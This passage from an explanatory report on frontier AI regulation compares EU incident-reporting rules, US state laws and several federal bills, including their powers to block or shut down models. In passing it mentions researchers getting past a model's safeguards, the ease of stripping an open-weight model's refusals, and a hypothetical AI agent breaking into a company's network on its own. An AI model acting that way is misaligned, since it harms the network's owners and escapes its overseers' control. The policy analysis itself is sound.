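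The code also sets deadlines for the first report on an incident. A developer has two days if its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of its weights, ten for one or more deaths, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. OpenAI might have had to report the Tumbler Ridge shooting if it had happened in Europe, although the company could have disputed whether ChatGPT contributed. The Grok images might also have counted, as a violation of people's rights.

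For the first year, the Commission could not punish a developer for breaking these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act gives developers of open-weight models some relief from paperwork, but those whose models are above the systemic-risk threshold have the same duties as other developers. After a model is released, the Commission can order its developer to stop distributing it, but people who have already downloaded it keep their copies.

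The Act does little about people who alter those copies. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the changes use more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. A person who does so to commit fraud still breaks the criminal law, but has no duty to test the altered model or report incidents.

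### From voluntary promises to state laws

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would test their models before release and let outsiders report weaknesses. The companies faced no penalties under the agreement for breaking these promises.

California's legislature tried to go much further in 2024 with the bill SB 1047. It would have required developers of the largest models to assess risks, take reasonable precautions and hire outside auditors. It also would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and let the state sue developers. Opponents feared that developers would stop publishing open-weight models because they could be held responsible for what others did with the copies.

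Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He agreed that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but objected that the bill singled out large and expensive models, when a small specialised one could be just as dangerous.

State lawmakers then turned from liability to transparency, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed while the next bills were still under debate. Three of them have become law:

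- **California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers also have to publish a report on each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. The law protects employees who report dangers.
- **New York's RAISE Act** takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has similar rules, but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident.
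- **Illinois's SB 315** also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require large developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028.

Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own published framework can be fined. But the law lets each company decide what its framework says, so a cautious company takes on stricter legal duties than a careless one. An outside auditor can usefully check whether a company followed its framework, but a company with a weak framework can easily pass that check.

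### Reporting without power to act

The state laws are open to an objection that critics make to transparency laws, which is that a state may learn of a danger and be unable to do anything about it. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but no state agency can order a developer to patch a model or take it offline. For the company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine for one violation in California would be about 1/600 of the largest possible fine in Europe.

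| | China's Interim Measures | EU AI Act, for systemic risk | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Services offered to the public in mainland China | Models trained with over 10²⁵ calculations, and others the Commission adds | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ calculations, with most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Due before release | Security assessment, if the service could sway public opinion | Testing, risk assessment and risk reduction | A published framework and a report on the model |
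| Due after an incident | Stop the output, correct the model, report | Report within 2 to 15 days under the code | Report within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York) |
| Who can order a fix or a halt | Regulators | The European Commission | No state agency |
| Open-weight models | Covered when someone offers them to the public in China | Full duties | Same duties as closed models |

The state laws also define danger narrowly. In SB 53, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The attacker in Tumbler Ridge killed eight people and injured about 25, which is below that threshold. The Grok images harmed far more people, but the law does not cover that kind of harm. Scams that take small sums from many victims are also unlikely to qualify.

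State laws may not require developers to report even a serious jailbreak. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares state laws with a federal draft, notes that the state definitions of a critical safety incident generally require actual harm, such as a death or an injury. Amazon's researchers harmed nobody when they got past Fable 5's safeguards, so Anthropic would probably not have had to report their discovery.

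Supporters can reply that publication and reporting have to come first, because officials who know little about the models would use stronger powers badly. The reports may also help prosecutors show later that a company knew about a danger. CSIS sees a growing consensus on published safety frameworks, which are common to both the European code and the American state laws. These are reasonable arguments for starting with transparency but weaker ones for stopping there, since even a perfect reporting system leaves the developer to decide whether to fix a model.

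### The burden on small firms

Start-ups and open-weight developers have long argued that safety rules favour large companies, which can afford lawyers and auditors. The state laws address this concern by setting high thresholds. Few companies have both trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and earned $500 million in a year. Some duties, such as reporting incidents, also apply to developers of such large models that earn less, but a start-up that builds a product on someone else's model has no duties under these laws.

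The thresholds answer the objection well, but they create the problem Newsom raised, because a small but dangerous biology model could fall far below them. They also cover less as training becomes more efficient. If better algorithms cut the computing needed by two-thirds a year, a developer could match today's 10²⁶-calculation model in two years with about a ninth as many calculations. The American laws would not apply to that developer, although its model could do the same harm. This is less of a problem under the European Act, because the Commission can add a model based on its abilities.

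### The July version of the FRONTIER Act

While the states passed laws, the federal government relied mostly on cooperation. In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit their most advanced models for a voluntary 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The same week a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft of a broad AI law, the Great American AI Act. Seven weeks later Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the draft's rules on advanced models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

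The bill divides developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier must meet its duties and those of any tier below it, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
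| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; have an independent audit every year; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in three years | Let a licensed outside organisation assess its precautions continuously |

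Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents the bill as risk-based. The bill sorts companies into tiers partly by development spending, which keeps small firms out of the upper tiers. But a company must also meet a sales threshold to enter those tiers, so a laboratory that spends $5 billion on a model and sells almost nothing would stay in the lowest one, with no duty to publish a framework or hire an auditor. A new Commerce Department official could raise the thresholds, but the summary does not mention any power to lower them as training gets cheaper.

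The outside organisations would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict a model, including one that the company used only internally. Breaking such an order could cost $10 million a day. Breaches of the other duties could cost $1 million a day, so a three-month violation could cost about 90 times California's maximum for a single violation.

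The bill would therefore have given the federal government a power that the states lack, but only for extreme cases. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary published the week the bill appeared, points out that the government would hear about a wide range of incidents but could act only on very large ones. The text of the bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), defines a catastrophe almost as the state laws do, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. For misuse, the model must also help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon in a way that is "not otherwise publicly available".

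Another commentary, *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, found a more basic weakness in the bill, which creates the new Commerce official's post in a single line among the definitions. That official would do most of the work and have to write the main rules within 180 days. Without a clear structure, the office might struggle to license auditors and read companies' reports in time.

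### The argument over state laws

The July bill would also have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic AI risks. Trahan's summary cites the laws of California, New York and Illinois as examples of what the bill targeted. Companies and many members of Congress prefer a single national rule because developers release the same model everywhere, and 50 sets of deadlines and definitions would add cost without necessarily improving safety.

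Safety advocates feared that Congress would replace working laws with something weaker or poorly enforced. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI called the broader June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its override of state laws was so sweeping that passing it unchanged would do more harm than good. He wanted Congress to narrow the override instead of abandoning the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* raised the same objection to the July bill and added that it gave employees no way to report violations. California already protects employees who report violations.

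The advocates have largely won this argument for now. In September, Senate negotiators were still working on a draft that combined an override of state laws with a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By December, none of the three leading bills would override stronger state laws.

### Three bills and a leaked draft

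Those three bills are the revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a draft by two House Democrats and one Republican. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

Anthropic had been circulating its own draft, which Politico published in October. According to The Next Web, safety advocates thought the draft was weaker than the main bill then before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the draft's wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

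| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies | Evaluators who need no licence |
| What release depends on | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Meeting the government's safety standards | No ban unless a court agrees |
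| Who can block a model | The government | The government, by refusing approval | The Commerce Secretary | The government, after proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court |
| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain | Some overridden, but under revision |

A company that pays its own evaluator may look for a lenient one. FRONTIER's July version tried to prevent this by licensing evaluators and having Congress's auditors report each year on their independence. SAFE AI would instead have government staff test a model before the company used it, even internally. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of an earlier blueprint for testing, supports using government testers. It argues that they could be faster and more independent than a new private industry, since they would have only about five leading companies to cover.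 But it warns that a testing requirement will be effective only if CAISI, the government's testing centre, has enough staff and tools to keep up with every release.

SAFE AI would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. This clearly covers an AI agent that breaks into a company's network by itself, but less clearly covers a model that does exactly what a criminal asks. The rule may therefore do less about misuse than about misaligned models.

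Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE AI the strongest of the three but criticise its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months to start. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, they could match the best closed models available at the bill's passage well before the testing rules applied.

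None of these proposals is close to becoming law:

- **FRONTIER.** The July version, H.R. 9925, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and was still pending there when LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) recorded its progress in September. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of her revised version, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.
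- **SAFE AI.** Its sponsors published an outline on the same day, in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). By early December they had a discussion draft.
- **MONITOR.** Schiff announced the bill on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service.

The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then lapse. Sponsors will almost certainly have to start again in the next Congress. Eleven AI bills cleared committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described President Trump as still opposed to regulation that month.

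The White House has nevertheless kept adding its own demands. According to Hashim and colleagues, its SI Force has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. They also think MONITOR's approval system would in effect write the administration's current practice into law. Developers may therefore face something like licensing even if Congress does not act, but without the published standards and rights of appeal that a law could provide.

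### Blocking a model on thin evidence

The Fable 5 suspension came with little notice or explanation, which shows why companies worry about a power to block. Trahan called the existing federal approach "ad hoc, opaque and blunt" (Whitford, 2026, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*).

The July FRONTIER bill tried to address this by limiting emergency orders. An order would have to state its basis and what the company must do to have it lifted. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, but it would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days unless the Secretary made a new one. The company could ask for a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and the company could then go to court. No federal official could use another law to restrict a model on these grounds.

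These rules would have changed the substance of the June dispute more than its length. The suspension lasted 18 days, well within the limit for a provisional order, and the Secretary could have skipped advance notice if the danger seemed too urgent to wait. But the government would have had to show that the jailbreak gave attackers help they could not get elsewhere, and Anthropic denied that it did.

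Anthropic's draft would protect developers more, because the government would have to persuade a court before it could block a model. That makes a mistaken shutdown less likely, but it could delay action by days while a jailbreak spreads online. For urgent cases, a provisional order with a prompt hearing seems a better balance, provided officials cannot keep renewing it on the same evidence. MONITOR's approval system is meant to avoid such emergencies by reviewing models before release. But an understaffed agency could delay a harmless model for months, and reviewers cannot anticipate every jailbreak that people find later.

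A shutdown order also requires a developer that can carry it out. In July, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). Anthropic could already do this with Fable 5. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this to copies on other people's computers, so the rule could either exempt those copies or make such models impossible to publish lawfully, depending on how regulators interpret it.

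### Models published abroad

For open-weight models, intervention is effective only before publication. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an earlier proposal, a 2025 bill that would have banned developers from deploying an advanced model, "including open-source release", unless they took part in a government evaluation programme. Developers would also have had to hand over the model's code, training data and weights on request.

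A law like this could stop an American company from publishing a dangerous model, but many of the best open-weight models come from China. Z.ai could release GLM-5.3 on a Chinese website, and an American could download it even if the company had no office, customers or bank account in the United States. The European Act covers foreign companies that put a model on the European market, and the Commission could fine one that ignored it. But the fine would be harder to collect from a company with little property in Europe, and it would not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

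American developers therefore complain that strict rules would burden them while their rivals' models spread freely. The complaint is strongest for ordinary hacking and fraud, where criminals don't need the best model. But as long as a new ability exists only in American closed models, American law can reach every company that has it.

Governments can use what developers report during those months to warn hospitals and software makers, although these laws do not require anyone to act on the warning. The laws also can't stop a foreign company from publishing its model. Preventing that would take an agreement with the country where the company operates.
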